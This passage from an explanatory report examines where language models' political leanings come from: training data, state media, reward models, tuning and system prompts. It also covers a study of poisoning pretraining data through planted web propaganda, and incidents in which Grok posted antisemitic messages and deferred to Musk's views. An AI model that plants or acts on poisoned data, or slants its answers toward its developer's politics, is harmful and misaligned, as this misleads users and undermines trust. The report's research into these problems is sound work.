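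They randomly sampled 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main collection and 200,000 from most of the others, and took the smallest collection whole. They left out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model assigned a leaning, its label counted. If the two models chose opposite leanings, Gemma's label counted.

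| Collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pre-training of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pre-training of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT collection | Example conversations for OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
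| DPO collection | Preferred and rejected answers for OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, and the imbalance was much greater in the post-training data. On average, 5.4 percent of the pre-training documents had a political leaning, compared with 2.46 percent of the post-training documents.

The topics of the post-training documents suggest one possible reason. Ceron and colleagues grouped the left- and right-leaning documents by topic, and some common topics in the post-training data had keywords like "stereotypes", "harmful", "inclusive" and "respectful". Some of the documents may be conversations in which an assistant declines to repeat a stereotype, and a classifier could count those conversations as left-leaning. The study did not test this explanation.

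The classifiers missed left-leaning texts more often than right-leaning ones. On a set of news articles labelled by people, they correctly identified 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, and called most of the rest neutral. On a smaller set of documents from the training data, they identified 89 percent of the right-leaning documents and 81 percent of the left-leaning ones. Correcting only for these misses raises Dolma 3's left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to between 1.9 and 2.3, so they probably make the imbalance look smaller than it is.

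Errors on neutral documents are harder to correct for. The classifiers labeled 14 percent of the neutral news articles as politically leaning. More than nine in ten documents in the training data are neutral, so even a far lower error rate could account for many of the documents in the table. The classifiers' instructions may also have biased the count, because they listed "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, although "estate tax" is the ordinary legal name.

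Ceron and colleagues checked the imbalance by looking at where documents came from. Among documents from 94 American news outlets with a known leaning, 80 to 86 percent came from left-leaning outlets, depending on the collection. This check is weaker than it looks because 74 of the 94 outlets were left-leaning. It was also not fully independent of the classifiers, since it covered only documents they had already labelled left or right.

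### Do models take the same positions as their data?

The study next compared the data with the models on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare and environmental protection. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each left- or right-leaning document supported or opposed each policy. The data's stance on a policy is the number of supporting documents minus the number opposing it, divided by the total of both. It ranges from −1, when every document with a position opposes the policy, to 1, when every one supports it. In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, so the stance is (839 − 217) / (839 + 217) = 0.59.

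Ceron and colleagues scored the models in a similar way, using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They gave each model 72 versions of each statement and collected 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 answers per statement.

| Model | Data | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, before post-training | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, before post-training | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
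| OLMo 3, after example conversations | SFT collection | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, after preference training | DPO collection | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, final version | DPO collection | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88, which is very high for social data. But each correlation is calculated from only eight points, one per issue, so the intervals are wide. Pythia's interval includes zero, so its result is not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues attribute this to the number of invalid answers it gave. The seven results are also not independent, because five come from versions of OLMo 3.

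The wording of the issues can by itself produce a high correlation between a collection's scores and a model's. Four of the policies are left-leaning, such as expanded social welfare, and four are right-leaning, such as restrictive migration. Any left-leaning collection or model will have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the others, so their scores will correlate even if the model learned nothing from that collection.

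The counts for RefinedWeb show how strong this effect can be. The left-leaning side is ahead on all eight issues, by 0.35 on average, and the standard deviation across issues is 0.17. Imagine a model with the same average and the same spread, but whose stronger and weaker issues have no relation to those in the data. The expected correlation is about

0.35² / (0.35² + 0.17²) = 0.81

Falcon 2's stances had a correlation of 0.88 with those in RefinedWeb, its training data. Most of that correlation could come from both leaning left, so it is little evidence that the model follows its data issue by issue. There is some sign of a closer match on "law and order", where most of the collections had their weakest stance and most of the models had no clear stance.

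The four pre-training collections also express similar stances. Their average correlation is 0.96, and RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. A model's answers would therefore match another model's data almost as well as its own, so the study cannot separate the effect of a particular collection from that of anything else these models share. Ceron and colleagues describe the link between data and answers as associative rather than causal.

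### Changing the data

An experiment could settle much of this by changing only the political balance of the training data. Researchers would prepare several versions of one collection, with ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of perhaps 1 to 2, 1 to 1 and 4 to 1, and keep the documents' topics and quality the same. They would train the same model from scratch several times on each version, because chance also affects the result. If the data causes the leaning, the models' positions should shift with the ratio. Changing only the documents about migration would test whether the stance on migration shifts while the other stances stay the same. Giving every model the same post-training would show how much of the difference between them remains afterward.

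The main obstacle to studying this is the cost of training large models from scratch. A cheaper design takes base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained, and swaps the data used to tune them. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used this design to study cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. Models with the same pre-training still resembled each other after tuning on different instructions. The study did not test political positions, which may behave differently, but the same design would work for them.

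### Why might text on the web lean left?

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) also found a left-leaning tilt in a different collection, C4, a large set of web pages used to train several well-known models. Of the 15 political topics it covered, social and cultural ones, such as abortion and gender equality, leaned strongly progressive, while economic ones were fairly balanced. This study also used language models as judges, so it could share some of the errors in Ceron and colleagues' count.

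Explanations for the tilt are mostly conjecture. Feng and colleagues found that the BERT family, for which books were an important source, gave more socially conservative answers than the GPT family, which relied more on web pages. They suggested that modern web text is more liberal than older books. But the families also differ in design and size, and some GPT models had undergone post-training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of books.

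Another guess is that developers' quality filters favour the kind of text that liberal, educated people write. Ceron and colleagues' figures give this little support, because the two pre-training collections they describe as least curated, RefinedWeb and the Pile, have higher left-to-right ratios than the other two, Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3. But the collections differ in many other ways, and nobody has compared the same documents before and after filtering.

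Limits on access could also skew the training data. Many publishers charge readers or block the programs that collect pages for training. If outlets on one side do this more often, the other side will have a larger share of the data than it has of the public debate. This remains untested for ordinary left-right politics, but there is better evidence about governments that control the press.

### State media in training data

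Governments that control the press can publish large amounts of text for free and suppress articles that contradict it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, studied whether this affects models, using China as the main case. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and about 199,000 from an official study app. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training documents, for long passages that matched these articles.

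More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the name or term. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Other websites had spread the rest, so a developer could not remove the material just by excluding official sources.

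The training data for commercial models is secret, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models could complete distinctive phrases from the state's articles. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases word for word, which suggests the phrases were in their training data.

In a further experiment, Waight and colleagues continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, on one of three sets of documents. The sets were scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a random selection of other Chinese web pages. Every version then received the same kind of English-language post-training.

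After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. All three sets had some effect, but scripted news had the largest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democratic country.

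The comparison with news on the same topics is the strongest part of this evidence because it separates the effect of the government's wording from that of the subject matter. The 80 percent figure shows how often answers became more favourable, but not by how much. Adding a concentrated batch of Chinese text to a model with little Chinese is also quite different from training a commercial model, which would mix the same articles with far more text from other sources.

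Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking questions in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers about Chinese politics without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50 percent, as expected by chance. Questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party also tended to get more favourable answers in Chinese.

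The gap between languages may be due to state control, or people who write in Chinese may simply think better of China than people who write in English. To look beyond China, Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Countries with the freest press showed little difference, or a slight one in the opposite direction. This is a correlation, and countries with and without a free press differ in many other ways, but it is what we would expect if state media affects the models.

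The first versions of these tests used models that are now old. Waight and colleagues repeated the tests with the newest models available when the paper came out in 2026. They found the same results for memorised phrases, for Chinese and English questions, and for the 37 countries. The researchers expect such influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a great deal, repeats the same wording, and uses a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. They believe the influence so far has been largely unintentional, since the governments were writing for people. Now that governments know about it, they also have a reason to write for models.

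### Text that outsiders plant on purpose

In "data poisoning", someone plants text where a developer will collect it, in order to change how a model behaves. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined whether propagandists could do this through ordinary websites that they do not own. The researchers simulated the process without altering any real sites. They estimate that if someone tried to plant text on every page in the crawl, it would survive collection and filtering on about 0.13 percent of pages. By comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067 percent of the documents in the training dataset Dolma 3. A real campaign would achieve less than the estimate because it would not target every page.

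Graf and colleagues trained five small models from scratch, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and mixed traces of text that favoured one company over a rival into the training data. The largest model preferred the favoured company in 52.5 percent of comparisons without the planted text and in 71.5 percent with the largest amount of it. After post-training on clean data, these figures fell to 51.3 and 54.0 percent. Post-training removed more of the effect in larger models than in smaller ones.

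This experiment varied only the pre-training data, and it confirms that a very small share of the documents can change what a model prefers. However, it tested preferences between pairs of companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, which may be easier to shift than a position on abortion, a topic that appears in far more documents. The estimate for filtering comes from one published set of filters, and the large AI companies may use stricter ones.

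### Base models that look neutral

If pre-training data were the main source of a model's leaning, base models should already have it. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's base model mostly leaned the same way as its later versions, but less strongly. Other researchers have found base models to be close to neutral.

Aldahoul and colleagues gave questions from two American surveys to the base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The base models mostly scored near the political centre, although Llama was already on the Democratic side in one survey. After tuning, all three scored close to voters who call themselves strong Democrats. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning creates the partisan pattern or greatly amplifies it.

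*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) found something similar for preferences between countries. Bladon and Bent gave seven pairs of base and tuned models short stories about international disputes and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were nearly neutral towards China. The odds of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 siding with China were roughly even before tuning and about 18 to 1 afterwards.

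These results do not rule out an effect of pre-training data. A base model has no consistent voice, so its answers can average out near the centre even if its data contains strong positions. Aldahoul and colleagues' base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, which fits this explanation. Tuning may then make one voice much more likely than the rest. Bladon and Bent also accept that a multiple-choice test may miss a base model's leanings.

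Tuning can change the direction of a model's political bias, so a leaning in the pre-training data does not determine the final model's leaning. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) found this in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* by comparing base models with their tuned versions. Before testing the models, they gave them real people's survey answers as examples, which made the results more stable.

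## What do tuning and developers' instructions change?

After pre-training, a developer can shift a model's political leaning through example conversations, ratings of its answers, written principles and system prompts. The first three change the model's parameters. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes without changing them.

### From a rater's choice to a model's answer

When developers tune a model on example conversations, they train it to reproduce the assistant's replies. If the assistant in the examples avoids taking sides on abortion, the tuned model usually will too. Examples that have nothing to do with politics can also affect the model's political views. If every reply sounds like a careful, university-educated professional, the model may pick up the views that such people tend to express in its pre-training data.

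Raters compare pairs of answers. In the standard formula, if a reward model scores answers A and B as r_A and r_B, the odds that a rater prefers A are e^(r_A − r_B). If 60 percent of raters prefer an answer that supports a rent cap to one that opposes it, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the supporting answer should score higher by log 1.5, or about 0.41.

The developer then tunes the main model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out the result that this training aims for. For two possible answers, it amounts to

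odds after tuning = odds before tuning × e^(β(r_A − r_B))

where β is larger when the penalty for drifting is smaller. If β is 4 and the model supported the cap in half of its answers before tuning, its odds rise from 1 to 1.5⁴, or about 5.1. It now supports the cap in 84 percent of its answers, although only 60 percent of raters preferred that side. A model that started at 20 percent would end at 56 percent. Real training only approximates this formula, but it shows how tuning can amplify a mild preference among raters, and why the starting point still matters.

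Written principles can replace many of the raters. The developer writes a list of rules, for example that answers should avoid harm, and has a model use the list to compare answers. A few employees can then edit the rules to change which answers are favored in thousands of comparisons. But a short rule leaves much of the interpretation to the model, because "avoid harm" doesn't specify whether abortion or restricting it is harmful.

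### Reward models trained on facts

A reward model could lean left simply because its raters do. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tried to remove the raters' influence by training reward models only on true and false statements. To test the models for political bias, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic. For example, one left-leaning statement was that the law should require paid family leave, and a right-leaning one was that employers should decide.

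Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average in tests. The gap was widest in the largest model, but the models also differed in their training data.

Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Pythia models of three sizes, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on four collections of true and false statements. The collections covered science, facts from Wikipedia, questions that tend to draw false answers, and basic general knowledge. The researchers removed the little political content they found. The reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection, and the gap usually grew with model size. The gap was especially wide on climate, energy and labour unions. On taxes and the death penalty, right-leaning statements scored higher.

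The lean might arise because true statements share wording patterns with left-leaning ones. To check this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple program that uses only short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean for the general-knowledge collection but showed no clear relationship to the results for the other three. The researchers did not determine the cause.

The left lean plausibly comes from pre-training. Training a reward model only on facts such as "the Danube is not in Africa" teaches it nothing about unions, so its score for a statement about unions probably reflects associations from pre-training. Pythia's pre-training data leaned left by Ceron and colleagues' count. All 12 cases used Pythia models, so they are closer to one repeated result than to 12 independent ones.

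Christian and colleagues provide better evidence that reward models inherit values from the models they are built on. They compared ten public reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, using questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and success, while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and friendship. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the gap, and even then models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the others.

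The Llama-based models favoured words about fairness, which American liberals tend to stress, but also words about authority, which conservatives tend to stress. These differences are therefore not clearly left or right.

Later work complicates the left-leaning result. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models with answers to Pew surveys. The models most resembled people from the American South with less formal education, and matched people with strong political ideologies poorly. One of the seven, UltraRM, had leaned left in Fulay and colleagues' test. The difference in methods may explain the conflict. Fulay and colleagues compared only the scores of opposing statements, while Elle converted the scores for each set of survey answers into shares. When the scores are close together, the shares are nearly even, so they resemble the answers of any group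 whose members disagree with one another.

A similar link with size appears in finished chatbots. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the statements from Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and found that larger ones agreed more with left-leaning parties. Some of this trend may come from small models that answer almost at random and so score near the centre, as the smallest Gemma model did on the Political Compass Test.

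### Must a harmless and honest model lean left?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the lean follows from what developers are trying to achieve. The argument has three main premises:

1. Developers train models to be harmless, which in practice means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment. These aims match the moral concerns that liberals stress most. Company guidelines don't tell models to honour loyalty, authority or sanctity, which conservatives also value.
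2. Developers train models to be honest. On climate change and vaccines, this means following the scientific consensus, which people on the far right reject more often.
3. Left-wing politics tends to do less harm. Hagendorff cites research that links left-led governments to lower military spending, less inequality and longer lives.

A model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, and researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against harmlessness and honesty.

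The first premise depends on which harms count. Someone who believes that a foetus has a right to life sees abortion as a grave harm, and someone worried about crime may see a short sentence as a harm to the next victim. An instruction to avoid harm favours the liberal answer only if the developer has already settled such questions in the liberal way. Hagendorff accepts that a "right-wing alignment" could emphasise community, authority and sacredness, but replies that developers don't currently consider these values. That describes current practice but doesn't make the result unavoidable.

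Even on the liberal view of harm, the premise mostly concerns cultural questions, since a rule against demeaning minorities has little bearing on tax rates or state ownership.

Honesty constrains what a model says about facts, and facts don't always favour the left. If research shows that rent caps reduce the number of flats to let, an honest model has to report it. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues' result to support the second premise and suggests that accepting the consensus on climate and public health explains the result. But the training statements Fulay and colleagues used had almost no political content, and the leftward lean was also strong on labour unions, where no scientific consensus settles what a government should do.

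The third premise rests mainly on correlations between governments and outcomes, which can have other causes. It also doesn't explain how those outcomes would affect a model's political positions, since nothing in tuning requires a model to base its position on taxes on life expectancy figures.

Conservatives have questioned the broader link between the left and alignment, the field's term for making AI systems act as people intend. *Making a conservative case for alignment* argues that preventing AI from disempowering humanity is conservative in the most basic sense, because it preserves what people already value. This answers the idea that alignment as a whole belongs to the left, but it doesn't address rules on hate speech.

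Differences between companies are harder to explain if a model's political leaning is inevitable. A report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, measured political leaning in four ways and found that most chatbots lean left, but to varying degrees. On the −2 to +2 scale of Törnberg and Schimmel's compass test, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored −0.42, while the other five models scored between −1.10 and −1.23. Meta had announced that it wanted to remove bias from its Llama models, which it said had historically leaned left. If harmlessness and honesty determined a model's position, the gap would mean that Llama 4 is less harmless or less honest than the others.

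The decisive test would be whether a centrist or right-leaning model can do as well as its rivals on separate measures of honesty and harmlessness. Without such a model, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that common ways of defining harm make models more likely to give liberal answers on some cultural questions.

### Tuning a model towards a chosen ideology

Researchers have deliberately shifted models' politics both left and right with little data and equipment. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (*PoliTune*, 2024) tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on material derived from either Truth Social, which has a conservative audience, or Democratic forums on Reddit. They used a single graphics processor and changed only a small fraction of the parameters.

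Tuning on raw posts shifted the models inefficiently. Agiza and colleagues therefore had a larger model, Llama 3 70B, select strongly political posts and write an instruction that each post could answer. For a second version of the data, it also wrote two replies to each instruction, one that fitted the target ideology and one that opposed it. The right-leaning data had 2,800 of these pairs and the left-leaning data had 2,300. They tuned the models directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

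GPT-4 then rated the tuned models' answers from 0 for strongly left to 20 for strongly right. Llama 3's ratings approached 20 after right-leaning training and moved left after left-leaning training, and its compass scores moved in the same directions. The ratings came from only four different questions, about the Republican Party, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and the model's own ideology, so they are weak evidence of how the models would answer everyday requests. The right-leaning models show that tuning doesn't always move a model left, but they don't refute Hagendorff, because Agiza and colleagues didn't test whether the models remained honest and harmless.

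Tuning can also teach models to distinguish similar political positions. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, trained three small models to represent five American positions, from the progressive left to the conservative right. They drew on 250,760 statements by 447 politicians and placed politicians on the scale based on which colleagues' bills they had sponsored. Each model first learned a broad left or right position and then a narrower one. Tuning made the models much better at representing these differences, while naming the ideology in the prompt added little.

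Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, studied how far prompts alone can shift a model's political answers. They wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom and counted how many answers differed between a left-wing and a right-wing version of the same prompt. For most models, a system prompt that assigned an ideology changed few answers, even when it listed positions on nine topics such as gun control and healthcare. The exceptions were Google's small Gemma 2 2B and two small versions of GPT-5. Adding four sample questions with politically slanted answers to the user's message had a larger effect, mainly on economic questions. The effect grew as the number of samples rose from one to nine.

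Some of this movement may reflect a greater readiness to say "yes" rather than a political shift. When Bianchi and colleagues reworded the questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models moved in the opposite direction from the one expected, which that readiness would explain. The Gemma and GPT-5 models still moved in the expected direction, and the GPT-5 models did so in all six languages tested later. System prompts therefore seem to have a weak effect mostly on small or older models. Newer ones can respond strongly to a single line, as Törnberg and Schimmel found when they introduced the asker as a conservative Republican.

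### Grok's changing instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users on his social network, X. Musk has promoted it as less influenced by liberal dogma than its rivals. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, so outsiders can compare Musk's stated aim with the instructions and the model's answers.

Several incidents in 2025 involved developers' instructions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that a change to Grok's system prompt in February briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Grok's developer blamed an employee. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

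In early July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. That month Grok also posted antisemitic messages, defended Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

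xAI's explanation for the antisemitic posts quoted an instruction telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that this line did not appear in the published history of Grok's prompts, which was therefore an incomplete record.

Grok 4, a new version of the model, had a separate problem. According to xAI, as quoted by Willison (2025), when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was made by xAI, so it searched for what Musk or the company had said and aligned its answer with that. xAI then added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis". A developer's politics can thus influence a model's answers through web search, even without an instruction to take a particular stance.

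The *New York Times* measured the overall effect of the changes by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved right, especially on government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) adds that about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

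Because the reporters reran old prompts, their test mainly measures the effect of instructions rather than retraining. It shows that a developer can shift many answers without changing the model's parameters, though not precisely. The counts don't measure how far each answer moved, so they can't establish Grok's resulting political position.

A *Washington Post* test in 2026 suggests Grok did not end up far to the right. According to the newsletter Capital Gains, it still gave left-leaning answers to open-ended questions slightly more often than right-leaning ones. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models gave progressive answers more often than neutral and conservative ones combined. The essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* disputes the *Post*'s methodology, so the exact shares are uncertain.

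### Models from different countries

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared a wider range of developers without asking models for political opinions. The researchers had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then gave each model its own descriptions in new conversations and had it rate, on a five-point scale, how favourable the writer was towards each person.

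Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable than American models answering in English towards many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The American models were more favourable towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. This comparison mixes the effects of the developer's country and the language. Differences between regions remained when Buyl and colleagues averaged over languages, so the language of the prompt doesn't explain the whole gap. Each model also rated its own text, and one may label "neutral" what another would label "positive".

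Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini was more favourable than an early version of Grok towards figures associated with equality and environmentalism, while Grok was more favourable towards those associated with national sovereignty. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok more than they resembled Gemini, so the difference is hard to attribute to Musk. In China, Alibaba's model was more favourable towards figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's was more favourable towards those associated with central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba was aiming at an international market and Baidu at a domestic one.

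The developer's country seems to matter most on questions about the state itself. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was one of the two most left-leaning of the six models Törnberg and Schimmel tested on the political compass, so it resembled its American rivals on ordinary left-right questions. Bladon and Bent found that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China only after tuning, which suggests a choice made during that stage. Chinese developers also have to follow national rules on political content. Waight and colleagues showed that state media in the training data can also push answers in China's favour, so a favourable answer about the Chinese government could come from tuning, training data or both.

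### How much is inherited and how much is chosen?

The effects of data and tuning multiply, so neither accounts for a fixed percentage of a leaning. Rozado, in *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, found that base models' policy proposals for the European Union were closer to the political centre than chatbots' proposals, which fits Aldahoul and colleagues' results. Tuning therefore adds a good deal to the leaning, but it builds on associations the model already has, some of which also remain in the reward model.

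Most of this change is probably unintended. The three models that moved close to strong Democrats in Aldahoul and colleagues' study came from developers in the United Arab Emirates, the United States and China, who are unlikely to have all wanted that result. Similar example conversations and rules about harm are a more plausible cause, although nobody has varied these one at a time in a large commercial model.

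Companies can also change a model's political leaning on purpose, with little effort. PoliTune needed only a few thousand training examples, and a few lines of instructions moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right. So a developer that keeps its model's default leaning is also making a choice, even if it never meant to give the model one.

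## Do these leanings appear in the text that users see?

A model's political leaning can affect users only if it appears in text they read. People ask chatbots for essays, news summaries or help with a ballot, and few ask whether the chatbot agrees that "the freer the market, the freer the people". A model's score on a quiz of such statements may therefore be a poor guide to what users see.

A model can present both sides in an essay but has to pick one in a quiz. Many requests also specify a position, so a user who asks for a speech against a wealth tax will usually get one, whatever the model's default position. Quizzes also average many subjects into one or two scores. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) point out in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* that a model can look neutral on a left-right scale and still write pro-environmental text about the climate and tough-on-crime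 text about gangs.

Models can refuse political quizzes far more often than they refuse to write about political issues. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes. But when Bruinsma and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write about Swedish political issues, each refused less than 1 percent of the time.

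### How often people ask about politics

Political requests are a small share of what people send to chatbots. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected the opening messages of 1.77 million real conversations. They removed messages that were not in English or were clearly unrelated to politics or writing, such as coding questions. They then used GPT-4 to flag messages that touched on a matter of public debate, and it flagged 32,100, or 1.8 percent of the original total.

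The true share is probably higher than 1.8 percent, because the researchers didn't check messages in other languages and a hand-labelled sample contained about as many borderline cases as clear ones. Some of the conversations also came from research projects, whose users may not resemble the public. Even at 1.8 percent, someone who starts ten conversations a day would raise a political subject about five times a month.

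In June 2026, a Pew survey found that about half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to States United's *AI and Elections*. Accounts of the survey differ on how many people use chatbots to search for information. *AI and Elections* reports about four in ten adults, but McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports 42 percent of chatbot users, which would be about a fifth of adults.

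Some people ask chatbots for help with voting. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles County voter who asked Claude for help with dozens of local contests. McQue reports that before the 2026 midterm elections, chatbots recommended candidates and got some facts about voting wrong.

### Requests from real conversations

To test models on realistic requests, Röttger and colleagues took the political messages that asked for help with writing and replaced the subject with a blank. They also removed other details tied to that subject and any wording that favoured one side, but left the rest as users had typed it, including spelling mistakes. They combined the 3,916 templates with 212 issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". This produced 2.49 million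 prompts.

The researchers ran 1,000 of the templates on eight models that were current in November 2024, including Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o mini. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled each text as a refusal or rated it on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con". It sometimes confused "only" with "mostly", but it almost never mistook support for opposition.

With neutral prompts, GPT-4o mini gave the same kind of response at least half the time on 180 of the 212 issues. On 69 of these, the usual response was neutral or balanced. On the other 111 it took a side, but some of those were issues like domestic violence, where hardly anyone would want a balanced essay. It usually wrote balanced texts about the ethics of abortion, but consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans.

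Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, using answers from iSideWith, a website where volunteers record their political views. A model's score on an issue is the share of its texts in favour minus the share against. If 60 percent of texts support a policy and 10 percent oppose it, the score is +0.5. All the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues. On average, they were about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

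This measure can make a balanced model look partisan. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, with a score of −0.04, so a model that wrote only balanced texts would have matched them almost exactly. But that doesn't explain the models' scores of about −0.5, which show more opposition than Democrats expressed. The website's volunteers may also differ from voters in general.

When a prompt asked for a particular side, the models usually complied. GPT-4o mini wrote mostly favourable texts on 167 issues when asked to be positive, and mostly critical ones on 197 when asked to be negative. However, it often added points from the other side that the user hadn't requested. The more consistently it praised something by default, the less often it wrote purely critical texts about it on request, with a correlation of −0.65 across issues. A default leaning can therefore affect even text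 whose direction the user has chosen. (Paired-prompt tests examine this more directly, by comparing matching requests from opposite sides.)

The eight models took very similar stances and differed most clearly on Chinese politics. Qwen, the only tested model family from a Chinese developer, often wrote neutrally about China's internet restrictions and favourably about its political system, while the other models were more critical.

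### People as judges

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the answers, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Participants compared answers side by side without knowing which model had written them, and gave 180,126 ratings in total.

Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans both saw nearly all the models as slanted towards Democratic views. They rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's Gemini models as the most neutral. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) quotes the study's finding that one widely used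 model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics.

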